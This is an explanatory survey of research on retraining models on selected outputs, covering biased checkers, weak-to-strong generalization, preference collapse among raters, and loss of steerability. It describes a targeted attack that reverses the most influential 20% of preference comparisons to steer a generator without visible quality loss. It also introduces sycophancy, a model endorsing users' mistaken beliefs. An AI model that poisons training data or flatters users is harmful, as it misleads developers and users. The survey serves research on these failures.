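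The outcome is different again when evaluators act one after the other. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a loop in which a company filters the outputs used for training and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share. If the two have some favorites in common, only those survive. If they have none in common, then under the paper's theorem the public only chooses among the company's favorites. In a test with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the public wanted replies of five or six words, the company wanted shorter ones, and the average length settled at about four words.

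The company's advantage depends on a simplification in the proof, which sets the next model equal to the company's selection. If both selections passed fully into the next model, the large-K rule would multiply each output's probability by both parties' appeal, and the order of selection would not matter. The outputs with the highest sum of the two rewards would win, even if they were neither party's first choice. For example, an answer that both score at 0.8 would beat one that the company scores at 1 and the public at −1.

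Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the parties' favorites differ, a loop in which they filter in sequence can't at once keep both sets of favorites, give both parties equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model. Two equally large groups of readers who choose side by side from many answers, as in the steak example, would meet all three conditions, with each view settling at 50%.

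### Sabotage and models that learn from each other

Wei and Zhang mainly study a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. They prove that the outputs' average appeal to genuine users keeps rising as long as appeal to the saboteurs is positively correlated with appeal to genuine users across the model's current outputs. If the correlation is negative, there is no such guarantee.

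One experiment used CIFAR-10 and simulated users who preferred the classes in a fixed order, with planes first and cars second. A reward model trained on the users' comparisons chose 25,000 of every 50,000 generated images for retraining. When the comparisons were left unaltered, planes became steadily more common. When a random 20% of the comparisons were reversed, the generator still made many planes and cars, though results varied a good deal between runs. When an algorithm chose which 20% to reverse, the generator eventually made mostly the classes the users liked least, including horses and ships.

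If a fifth of users simply held the opposite preference, by 0.5 units of reward, they would have no lasting effect under the large-K formula. The attack succeeded because it reversed the comparisons that most influenced the reward model. Image quality stayed about the same, so quality checks would not have revealed the attack. Adding real photographs brought the class proportions closer to those in the real data, but not to those users wanted. Repeated retraining moves a model toward whatever the selection process rewards, even when most of the people taking part want something else.

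Selection can also backfire without sabotage when models train on each other's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators side by side for 54 rounds. One evaluator was a color-based formula that scored warm tones higher, and the other scored cool tones higher. Half of each generator's training data was real and half was selected. The researchers then added more selected images to the first generator's data, raising their share to 60%.

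If no more than 30% of the first generator's synthetic images came from the second, the extra selection made its output warmer, as intended. In a setting where that share was larger, the same change made its output less warm, because the additional images reflected more of the conflicting taste of the second generator's evaluator. When the two generators depended heavily on each other, neither produced many images that its evaluator liked, and more selection made little difference. According to the theory, more selection always brings a single isolated model closer to its evaluator.

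Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test with two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. One model's task was to summarize long articles and the other's was to paraphrase short texts, but each trained only on material from the other's domain. Each model's scores hardly changed on its own task but improved on the other's texts. Where a model moves toward its evaluator can therefore depend on which prompts the training loop covers.

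## Retraining on what an imperfect checker accepts

A checker accepts or rejects each output separately, unlike people who pick a favorite by comparing outputs. For example, a judge model may discard answers below some standard. All accepted outputs then count equally in training. A tolerant checker might therefore seem harmless, since it would remove the worst outputs and leave the rest of the model's behavior alone.

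Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove that for one simple kind of model, repeated filtering draws the model to the center of the range that the checker accepts, even when the truth lies elsewhere in that range. The model may become more accurate and then less accurate on the way there.

### The checker's rule

The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number y from inputs x:

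y = x·θ* + random scatter

Here θ* stands for the true coefficients, which are unknown. The researchers first estimate them from real data. In each round, they use the current estimate to generate new data with the same amount of scatter. The checker discards some of this data, and the researchers fit a new estimate to only the accepted data.

The checker has a center, θc, which is its own best guess at the coefficients, and a tolerance, r. It accepts a data point if

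|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The left side is the gap between the data point and the checker's prediction. On the right, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and σc is an allowance for scatter. Yi and colleagues assume that the truth lies within r of the center. The checker's bias is the distance between the truth and the center.

Suppose we ask the cookery model how long to boil an egg and measure its answers in minutes from the right time, so the truth is 0. The answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The editor's own figure is a minute too short, so her center is −1. She has a tolerance of 1, just enough to include the truth, and allows another 0.8 for scatter, so she accepts anything from −2.8 to 0.8.

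In the first round she accepts about 12% of the answers, and these average 0.31, a large improvement on 2. But retraining keeps lowering the model's average after it reaches the truth. If its answers scatter evenly around 0, she rejects the 21% that are above 0.8 and only 0.3% at the low end, so the accepted answers average −0.36. She rejects equal shares at both ends only when the model's average is −1.

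### One round: less noise, more bias

Filtering can help even a model that has no systematic error. Suppose the first estimate is the average of 100 real timings, each with a standard deviation of one minute. Its expected squared error is 0.01, all of it due to chance. An editor with the same tolerance but the right center would cut off extreme answers on both sides, which pulls a slightly wrong estimate back toward the truth. By the formula in Yi and colleagues' Theorem 3.1, the expected squared error after one round is approximately

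0.0048 + 0.69/n

where n is the number of accepted answers. The first term is what remains of the original error, and the second is new sampling noise. With 1,000 accepted answers the total is 0.0055, a little over half the original error. With 100 it is 0.012, which is worse than not retraining at all. The break-even point is about 134.

If the editor's center is −1 instead, the round adds a squared bias of about 0.13, or 13 times the original error, and collecting more accepted answers does not remove it. The same editor can therefore greatly improve a model that is two minutes off but make an almost correct one worse.

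### Many rounds: convergence to the checker's center

Theorem 4.1 bounds the model's expected squared distance from θc after k rounds of retraining. The bound is the initial squared distance times ρ²ᵏ, where ρ is between 0 and 1, plus a term for sampling noise. If the number of accepted outputs per round grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to θc. If the number is fixed, the model ends up fluctuating near θc. Without a checker, as in model collapse, nothing pulls the estimate toward a particular value, and the noise accumulates.

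For the egg editor, ρ is about 0.69, so apart from noise, at most about 70% of the distance to her center remains after each round. The table uses exactly 70%. Filtering closes the distance faster when the model is far away, as the first-round drop from 2 to 0.31 showed, but the path has the same shape.

| Round | Model's average answer | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
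| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| no limit | −1.00 | 1.00 |

After three rounds, the model is far more accurate than the editor who trained it. Further rounds undo about half of the model's improvement, so it ends with half its original error. A developer who compared only the base model with the round-10 model would see a clear improvement and miss the decline after round three.

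The loop helps in the end only if the model starts farther from the truth than the checker's center is. A model that began at 0.5 would finish twice as far from the truth. One that began at −3 would improve steadily to −1 without passing the truth, so not every run with a biased checker gets better and then worse.

On average, though, a reversal is to be expected. Suppose the base model is equally likely to be off in either direction, with an expected squared error of V, and let B be the checker's bias. When a share s of the original distance to the center remains, the expected squared error is

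s²V + (1 − s)²B²

If V is 4 and B is 1, the expected squared error falls from 4 to about 0.8 after four or five rounds, then rises to 1. The best mixture is more accurate than either the base model or the checker because their errors are unrelated and partly cancel. For the same reason, even a checker worse than the model can help briefly. If V is 1 and B is 2, the first round lowers the error to 0.85, but the second raises it to 1.28.

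### Strictness and the shape of the range

The model reaches the same endpoint sooner with a stricter checker. Once the model is close to the editor's center, its remaining distance halves in about two rounds with a total tolerance of 1.8 minutes, and in about 25 rounds with a tolerance of 3 minutes. The more lenient editor easily accepts the truth but still draws the model to −1, so a wide tolerance slows the shift without correcting the bias.

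The range must have limits on both sides. Yi and colleagues prove in an appendix that with a limit on only one side, the estimate never settles and reaches values arbitrarily far from that limit. For example, an editor who rejected cooking times for eggs when they were too long, but never when they were too short, would keep pushing the times down.

The pull to the center also depends on what the model can learn. The theorems about selection by preference assumed a model that reproduces the selected outputs exactly. After the first round, such a model would give only answers between −2.8 and 0.8. The editor would accept all of them, and the average would stay at 0.31. The regression model can't learn the cutoff. It can only shift its average, so in every round it produces new answers outside the range and the editor removes them again. A language model is presumably somewhere in between,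 because it can learn many of a checker's limits but also generalizes beyond its training examples.

### The experiments

In simulations of the regression model over 60 rounds, the number of data points per round grew from 100 to 5,500. With a checker whose bias was 1, the estimate converged to the checker's center instead of the truth, and it converged faster when the tolerance was smaller. With an unbiased checker, the estimate kept improving and was better than without filtering. Results were similar with randomly chosen inputs and with accepted regions of a different shape.

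They also tested a small image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, served as the checker and kept the top 10% of the images for each digit. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated images with real ones; lower is better. With a checker trained on 60,000 real images, FID improved quickly and then leveled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. With checkers trained on fewer images, quality leveled off sooner or got worse, and without any checker the images deteriorated badly.

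Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to narrowing. The initial generator had been trained on data with little variety, and the checker disproportionately rejected the harder kinds of digit. Selecting separately for each digit kept an easy digit from crowding out the others, but it did nothing to preserve variety within each digit, such as among the 7s.

In a 50-round version, the researchers also measured how well the generator accounted for unseen real images, using a loss called the negative ELBO. The loss improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending near 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real images. Meanwhile, FID kept improving and the digits became sharper. The checker favored realistic-looking images, so FID, which measures realism, did not reflect the decline.

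The checker's extra knowledge mattered too. When the generator began with all 60,000 real images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved FID.

The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, to summarize news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers kept the 12.5% of generated summaries that shared the most words with reference summaries. Test scores rose and then stabilized, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. The experiment shows that good filtering can help over many rounds, but it doesn't test a biased checker, because the researchers selected summaries by comparing them with reference answers.

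*Spend Wisely* (2025) comes closer to showing a reversal in post-training. When a reward model selected the data and the amount of data per round stayed constant, performance rose and then fell. Increasing the amount from round to round generally prevented the fall, though some of those runs also declined after very long training. Bias in the reward model could explain part of this, but the effect of the amount of data suggests that bias wasn't the only cause.

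### How a model can learn more than its checker knows

The egg model was briefly more accurate than its editor because its answers happened to pass the correct one as they changed during training. Other work describes conditions under which a model surpasses its evaluator more reliably.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study one round of selection. A model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes, an imperfect checker keeps some of the labels, and a new model trains on those. Let φ be the chance that the checker keeps a correct label and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The theorem gives a breakdown point for the first model's error rate:

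1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

As the data grow without limit, the new model's accuracy approaches 100% below that error rate and 0% above it. This amounts to a majority vote, because accuracy approaches 100% exactly when more of the accepted labels are correct than wrong.

Suppose the first model is wrong 60% of the time, and the checker keeps 90% of the correct labels and 45% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 labels, the checker keeps 360 correct ones and 270 wrong ones. The first model's 60% error rate is below the breakdown point of 67%, so the new model learns to classify everything correctly, even though the checker misjudges 31% of the labels it sees.

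The theorem assumes that the checker decides on each example independently and that the inputs have very many dimensions. Yi and colleagues object that it treats errors as random noise on the labels, which largely cancels out in a large dataset, unlike a consistent misconception. Feng and colleagues' own simulations with limited data are consistent with this objection. They used a checker whose dividing line between the two classes was 15 degrees off. A model trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than one trained on more, possibly because the larger sets also taught the model the checker's error.

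They also tried a harder task, predicting a matrix's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterize it. The first model's top answer was within 1% of the truth for about a fifth of the matrices, but its 50 most likely answers included one that accurate for 60%, so it could produce many good answers that it couldn't pick out. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the first. Training on answers that an exact checker had accepted nearly doubled accuracy. They then had the checker also accept a random share of the wrong answers. The new model still did better than the first until that share reached roughly half.

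In their third experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 summarize news articles and then selected some of the summaries for retraining. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select them was no more useful than choosing at random. When Llama 2 selected the summaries to which it gave the highest probability, the retrained model surpassed the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favored examples that were easy to learn from. The selected summaries also came from a pool of many more articles than the original model had trained on, so they added new information.

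### Weak answers with an exact checker

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) ask how much outside help a retraining loop needs if the checker never errs. In each round, the model tries every question several times and the checker keeps the correct answers. If the model gets a question wrong on every try, the question goes to an outside labeler, whose answer enters the training data unchecked. The labeler may be wrong most of the time, as long as it gets some minimum share right on any set of questions it receives.

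Amin and colleagues prove that the model then approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose the labeler is right 10% of the time. Each round then solves at least 10% of the remaining unsolved questions. Once the model can sometimes answer a question, the checker picks out the correct answers, which come to fill the training data. With a suitably small weight on the labeler's answers, 74 rounds are enough to reduce the error to 1%. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly. It also makes the strong assumption that the labeler is right 10% of the time even on the hardest questions that remain.

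The labeler in the experiments was an untrained copy of the model, Gemma 2 2B, and it concentrated its attempts on the failed questions. The table gives accuracy on test problems from GSM8K, a school math dataset.

| Training | Rounds | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 21.9% |
| all of the model's own answers | 5 | 15.3% |
| only its correct answers | 5 | 37.1% |
| its correct answers plus the labeler's | 5 | 44.6% |
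| human-written solutions | 1 | 36.9% |

The final model was about twice as accurate as the labeler. On a set of programming problems, the methods that used the checker all scored between 32% and 33% on the test. On the training problems, keeping only correct answers raised the success rate for a single attempt from 23% to 63%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 69%. Adding the labeler's answers raised that share to 84%. So the checker alone made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and the labeler's answers helped it solve new ones.

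### Strong students with weak teachers

In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supplies the answers and a stronger one learns from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

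PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a test score, and the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. An added training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues reasoned that the student had already learned a good deal about the tasks in pretraining, so the labels only had to bring out that knowledge. Results were poor at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. Reward models do this task, so it is close to what evaluators do in many training loops.

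Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a 2026 test on similar preference data, in which the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3-4B-Base learned from a much smaller Qwen model. Two researchers spent a week improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. The agents were trying to raise the PGR, which can be calculated only with correct labels, so their search was guided by information that didn't come from the weak teacher. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

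### Which errors the student copies

These successes are compatible with Yi and colleagues' theorem because they depend on conditions that the theorem rules out. In the theorem, the checker has the same bias in every round, the model can express that bias exactly, and the influence of the original data fades until only the checker influences the model.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows why it matters what a model can represent. Its students are linear models, which copy the part of a teacher's error that they can represent and filter out the rest. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but students of the first group have an error of 3 and students of the second an error of 6. The groups differ only in that students can represent the largest error of the second group's teachers but not that of the first's.

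A language model can easily represent the false claim that searing a steak seals in its juices. If a cookery editor approves the claim every time, training gives the model no signal to filter it out. If she sometimes clicks the wrong button by accident, the model is much less likely to learn those errors because they follow no pattern. Burns and colleagues warn that their own setup may be too favorable in this respect, because future models will probably represent human behavior well, including human errors, whereas GPT-4 may have had no ready way to imitate a small model's mistakes.

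How long the student trains also matters. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's expected gain over its teacher to how much the two disagree. A student that comes to agree completely with its teacher can't be more accurate than it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore advises against training the strong model for too long. In the setting studied in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a student that stops early has learned the useful parts of the teacher's predictions, while the other parts of its own predictions have barely changed from their starting values.

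Limited data can have the same effect as stopping early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a student and teacher that are the same kind of linear model, both trained to completion. The student surpasses its teacher only if it gets enough teacher-labeled examples to learn from, but not so many that it picks up the teacher's noise. They cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that found a similar decline in language models trained on very many teacher-labeled examples.

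Most weak-to-strong experiments run for only one round, and in the egg example the model was still improving at that point. More rounds need not reverse the improvement if something keeps removing the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a network that predicts from the teacher's internal activity which of the teacher's labels are correct. The student trains only on labels predicted to be correct, then becomes the teacher for the next student, and the gains accumulate from one student to the next. The limit on these gains depends on how accurate the predictions are, and consistent errors in them could be passed on like any other checker's bias.

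Developers can't tell which errors a student will copy by looking only at the outputs of teachers and students. Li and Cai construct two situations in which all of these outputs are identical but the correct answers differ. The student is more accurate than its teacher in one situation and less accurate in the other. To tell the two apart, developers need some answers that another source has shown to be correct.

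## Training toward one side of a disagreement about values

Reasonable people disagree about whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the days open, and no outside source can settle the question. An evaluator who always prefers the detailed plan therefore isn't making a mistake that better data could reveal. But if training on that preference leaves a model unable to give the other answer, the model has lost a reasonable view. Dierking and colleagues used questions like this one to study what a model loses when its training favors one side.

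The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each dilemma offers two actions at opposite ends of a cultural dimension described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The six dimensions concern hierarchy, individualism, uncertainty, competition, long-term thinking and indulgence.

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, for 12 copies per setting. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 with SFT. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF. They used 1,417 multiple-choice questions for training and held back the other 1,536, including every question about work and family, to test whether the effects extended to new topics.

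The researchers decided in advance which side to favor, so the evaluator was a fixed rule rather than a person. Each run was a single round, with three passes through the same questions.

### A one-sided default and a lost alternative

The researchers measured three things on the held-back questions: default, steerability and recognition. The default is the side a model picks when the prompt mentions no perspective. To test steerability, they described one side and told the model to answer accordingly, then did the same for the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction both times. To test recognition, they asked the model which of the two actions matched a described view, again for both sides. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1, including those after a later repair.

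| Share of held-back questions | Before training | After SFT toward one side | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The starting default is 50% because the average includes two copies trained in opposite directions. SFT had almost the same effect on topics left out of training. On work and family questions, the models chose the trained side 99% of the time and were steerable on about 1%. This suggests they learned a general preference, such as for structure over flexibility.

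The fall in steerability is more serious than the one-sided default, because a customer who asked such a model for a loose itinerary would get a detailed one anyway.

In the DPO runs, GPT-4.1 mini trained at β = 2 picked the trained side almost every time by default but was still steerable on more than 80% of questions. At β = 0.05, it also picked the trained side almost every time by default, but it was steerable on fewer than 25% of questions. A developer who looked only at default answers would have seen little difference between these models.

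Multiple-choice tests make the loss look more complete than it is. The researchers also removed the two options and had Llama-3.1 answer in a few sentences. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view. When told to take the side opposite the trained one, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after. So a model that almost never picked the opposing option could still argue for it, though less fully. Its default answers also moved toward the trained side, from 4 to 6.09, even though it had never trained on free-form answers to these questions.

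The results for RLHF were less consistent. In multiple choice, Llama-3.1 picked the trained side by default 52% of the time at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05, and between 86% and 96% at β = 0.02 and below. Steerability also fell faster when β was smaller. In free-form answers, however, the loss of steerability depended on how long training lasted. The model scored 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001, so a stronger penalty (larger β) does not reliably protect steerability.

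The multiple-choice results for RLHF are also less certain than those for SFT. At β = 0.1, the trained models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, so the scores compare two unlikely outputs. Each setting had only one run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary by chance.

### Can't or won't

A model that ignores an instruction may be refusing to follow it, or it may no longer be able to identify which answer the instruction calls for. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify that answer. Only a small share of the failures looked like refusals.

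Dierking and colleagues then trained the one-sided Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while the models' default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. In free-form answers, steerability rose to 6.63, above the original 6.28. A small number of updates brought the opposing view back, so SFT can't have erased it.

Part of the recovery after the repair may come from practice on a similar task, because recognition prompts and steering prompts use similar wording. One of the 12 models also lost its trained default, which fell to 35%.

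A second experiment weakens the case that poor recognition explains poor steering. It used 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans give opposite answers. SFT toward one group raised the average default to 93% and lowered steerability from 46% to 31%. But recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the fall in steerability here. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability to 66%.

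### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

The evaluator in most of these runs was unanimous, but real raters disagree. For a question with two answers, A and B, the exponential formula and the Bradley–Terry model combine into a rule about odds:

new odds of A = base odds of A × (raters' odds of A)^(1/β)

If 55% of raters favor A, the raters' odds for A are 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1. With β = 1, the rule multiplies the base model's odds by 1.22. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.22 to the tenth power, or 7.4, and with β = 0.05, by 1.22 to the twentieth power, or 55. The table shows A's share after training if the base model starts evenly split.

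| Raters who favor A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This happens even with a perfect reward model, because the optimization turns a correctly recorded mild preference into a strong one. As before, twenty rounds at β = 1 can have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05.

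Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a model virtually disregards the minority's preference. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, a 51% majority is enough to cause it. With a penalty, the result also depends on the base model's imbalance. Suppose the base model gives answer A only 20% of the time and 55% of raters favor A. Training with a penalty weight of β = 1 raises A only to 23%, while β = 0.05 raises it to 93%. A β of about 0.13 would reproduce the raters' 55%, but only for questions with this starting point and majority.

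Xiao and colleagues found that when they drew two answers to the same prompt, Llama-2-7B usually assigned one of them nearly all of their combined probability, possibly because the answers differed in length. These are probabilities of exact wordings, though, and many wordings can express the same view, so the imbalance between views may be smaller.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, measured by entropy. In theory, this makes the model's preferences match the reward model's exactly, regardless of the base model's preferences. In practice, OPT-1.3B, a small model, had trouble producing natural sentences when trained with the pure version. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and the reward model may not score them low enough to discourage them. A modified version kept the ordinary penalty for text that is unlikely under the base model. In Llama-2-7B,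 it lowered the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also attribute the problem to the training objective. They show that with common settings, such as a small β, even a model that fully optimizes the objective puts most of its probability on one kind of answer, so a better training algorithm would only reach that result more reliably.

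GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, raises the reward for good answers that the base model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally likely. In the earlier rice example, the model recommended simmering three times as often as boiling, and readers liked both equally. With β at 0.1, adding 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11, to the reward for boiling would make the two equally common. They report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality in tests on language models and a chemistry model. MARA evens out only the answers that already count as good, so it helps a minority view only if that view's reward is high enough.

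Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At β = 0.001, Llama-3.1 took the majority's side by default 92% of the time when the labels were unanimous. Reversing 25% of them made no real difference (93%), but reversing 45% lowered the figure to 70%.

The reward models explain both results. Each question had only one label, so a reward model could learn the majority's side only from the pattern across questions. With 25% of the labels reversed, it still favored the majority's side on nearly every question. With 45% reversed, it favored that side on only about two thirds of the held-back questions, close to the language model's 70%. A reward model can therefore turn a 75% majority into near-unanimity before the language model's training begins.

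### Whose opinions released models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar and colleagues, is the best-known early study of this question and compared models' answers with Pew survey data. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, cites it as showing that fine-tuned models lean left, which is different from tending to agree with whichever user is asking. Xiao and colleagues cite its finding that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%.

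*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models before and after post-training, using Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Both tests used 59 Pew questions about economics. In one, the model repeatedly answered as a single respondent, and the researchers compared the mix of answers with the survey. In the other, it predicted the survey percentages directly. The table gives the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey, so lower is better.

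| Model | Answering as respondents, before post-training | Answering as respondents, after | Predicting percentages, before | Predicting percentages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Post-training made all three models worse at reproducing the range of opinion, but two of them became better at describing it. This fits a narrowing of their default answers better than a loss of knowledge. The models weren't especially accurate before post-training either, since spreading the answers evenly over the options would give an error of 27.1%. Those earlier versions did better on a second measure, which gives credit for answers close to the right one.

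The models also answered differently before and after post-training when told to respond as a Republican, a Protestant or a member of another group. Before post-training, they shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. Afterward, they exaggerated the differences to roughly twice their real size, so the post-trained models did respond to the instruction but tended toward caricature.

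*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a much weaker response. Replacing a respondent's entire demographic identity in the prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and did not reliably move them toward the group's real views. Dierking and colleagues' results also suggest that naming a group steers a model only weakly. Before they trained it, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions when the prompt described a value but on only 46% when it named a political group, though the questions also differed.

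Testing a model's leaning doesn't show where the leaning came from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content in pretraining data as in post-training data. Raters may therefore preserve a leaning they didn't cause. Llama-3.1 gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions before Dierking and colleagues trained it. Someone who tested it only after training toward that group would have attributed the leaning to that training, though most of it was already there.

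### Did anyone measure the raters' own opinions?

None of the studies described here tested the whole path from raters' opinions to a model's opinions. To do that, researchers would need to ask raters for their opinions, have them choose between outputs, train a model on those choices, and compare the model's opinions with the raters'. The first step matters because raters' choices can differ from their opinions. A rater who thinks every trip needs a plan may still choose the answer that favors less planning because it is better written.

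Dierking and colleagues used no raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favored the opinions of some social groups over others, and that different models ranked the groups similarly. This shows whose opinions the rewards would favor in training. But reward models are usually built from language models that already favor some opinions, so the opinions they reward may not be the raters'.

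There is evidence for parts of the process by which evaluators' beliefs could shape a model's. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a study by Sap and colleagues that found people's beliefs and identities influenced what they labeled as toxic language. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) examined whether such differences carried over to trained models. Republicans, Democrats and independents labeled user comments on LGBTQ+ news, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each group's labels. The models agreed with one another more than the groups of people did, but political differences remained. These models only classified comments and did not give opinions of their own.

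Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary post-training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recorded their political orientation and had them rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts. They used DPO to train separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

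The researchers did not test which opinions the models expressed. Raters with the same politics also disagreed considerably about which responses were toxic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, liberals scored 0.39 and conservatives 0.33. A rater's political label therefore poorly predicts any one judgment. So far, the evidence shows that models move toward the views that evaluators' choices reward, but not how closely those views match the evaluators' own.

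### Setting a target for each view

Weaker training would preserve more minority views, but it would also preserve more errors. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers decide how often each view should appear and add a second penalty for missing that target. If λ is the weight of the new penalty, the ideal result is

share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = λ / (λ + β)

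When λ is large compared with β, the shares end up close to the target. Answers that express the same view keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them, so well-written answers remain more likely than badly written ones.

With the same 55% majority, an evenly split base model and β at 0.05, ordinary RLHF produces answer A 98% of the time. An even target with λ = 1 lowers that to 55%, and the share stays at about that level even as β approaches zero. With λ at 0.1, the target has less effect and A's share is 79%.

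The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One judge model identifies prompts that touch on the disagreement, and another rates each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Dierking and colleagues tried it in two runs on a version of Llama 3 8B. Each run rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target for a second dimension.

In the first run, which rewarded a view favoring competition, the average probability of that view rose from 43% to 97%. On questions about hierarchy, the divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, which rewarded a view favoring indulgence, the probability of that view rose from 82% to 91%. On questions about individualism, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. Many of those questions also involve indulgence, so the reward partly conflicted with the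 target.

These are early results. The same judge guided the training and measured its success, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability. The target applies to all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet an even target by always favoring hierarchy at work and always opposing it in families, without varying its answer to a given question. Developers must still decide which kind of pluralism they want.

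Jo took a more direct approach and fine-tuned the very small Llama-3.2 1B on the survey percentages themselves. On questions the model had not seen, its average distance from the survey answers fell from 0.22 to about 0.13. But when Jo trained the model to match the answers people gave for the game show *Family Feud*, it lost some of its ability to write creatively, so teaching a model the right mix of answers to one kind of question can damage its performance on unrelated tasks.

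## People who reward agreement and learn from the model they rate

In the earlier examples, an evaluator favored the same answers no matter who asked the question. But users often reveal their beliefs when they ask, and raters may prefer answers that agree with those beliefs. Training on those choices can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tends to endorse what its user believes even when the user is wrong. The model's answers may then change what users believe, and so change the choices used in the next round of training.

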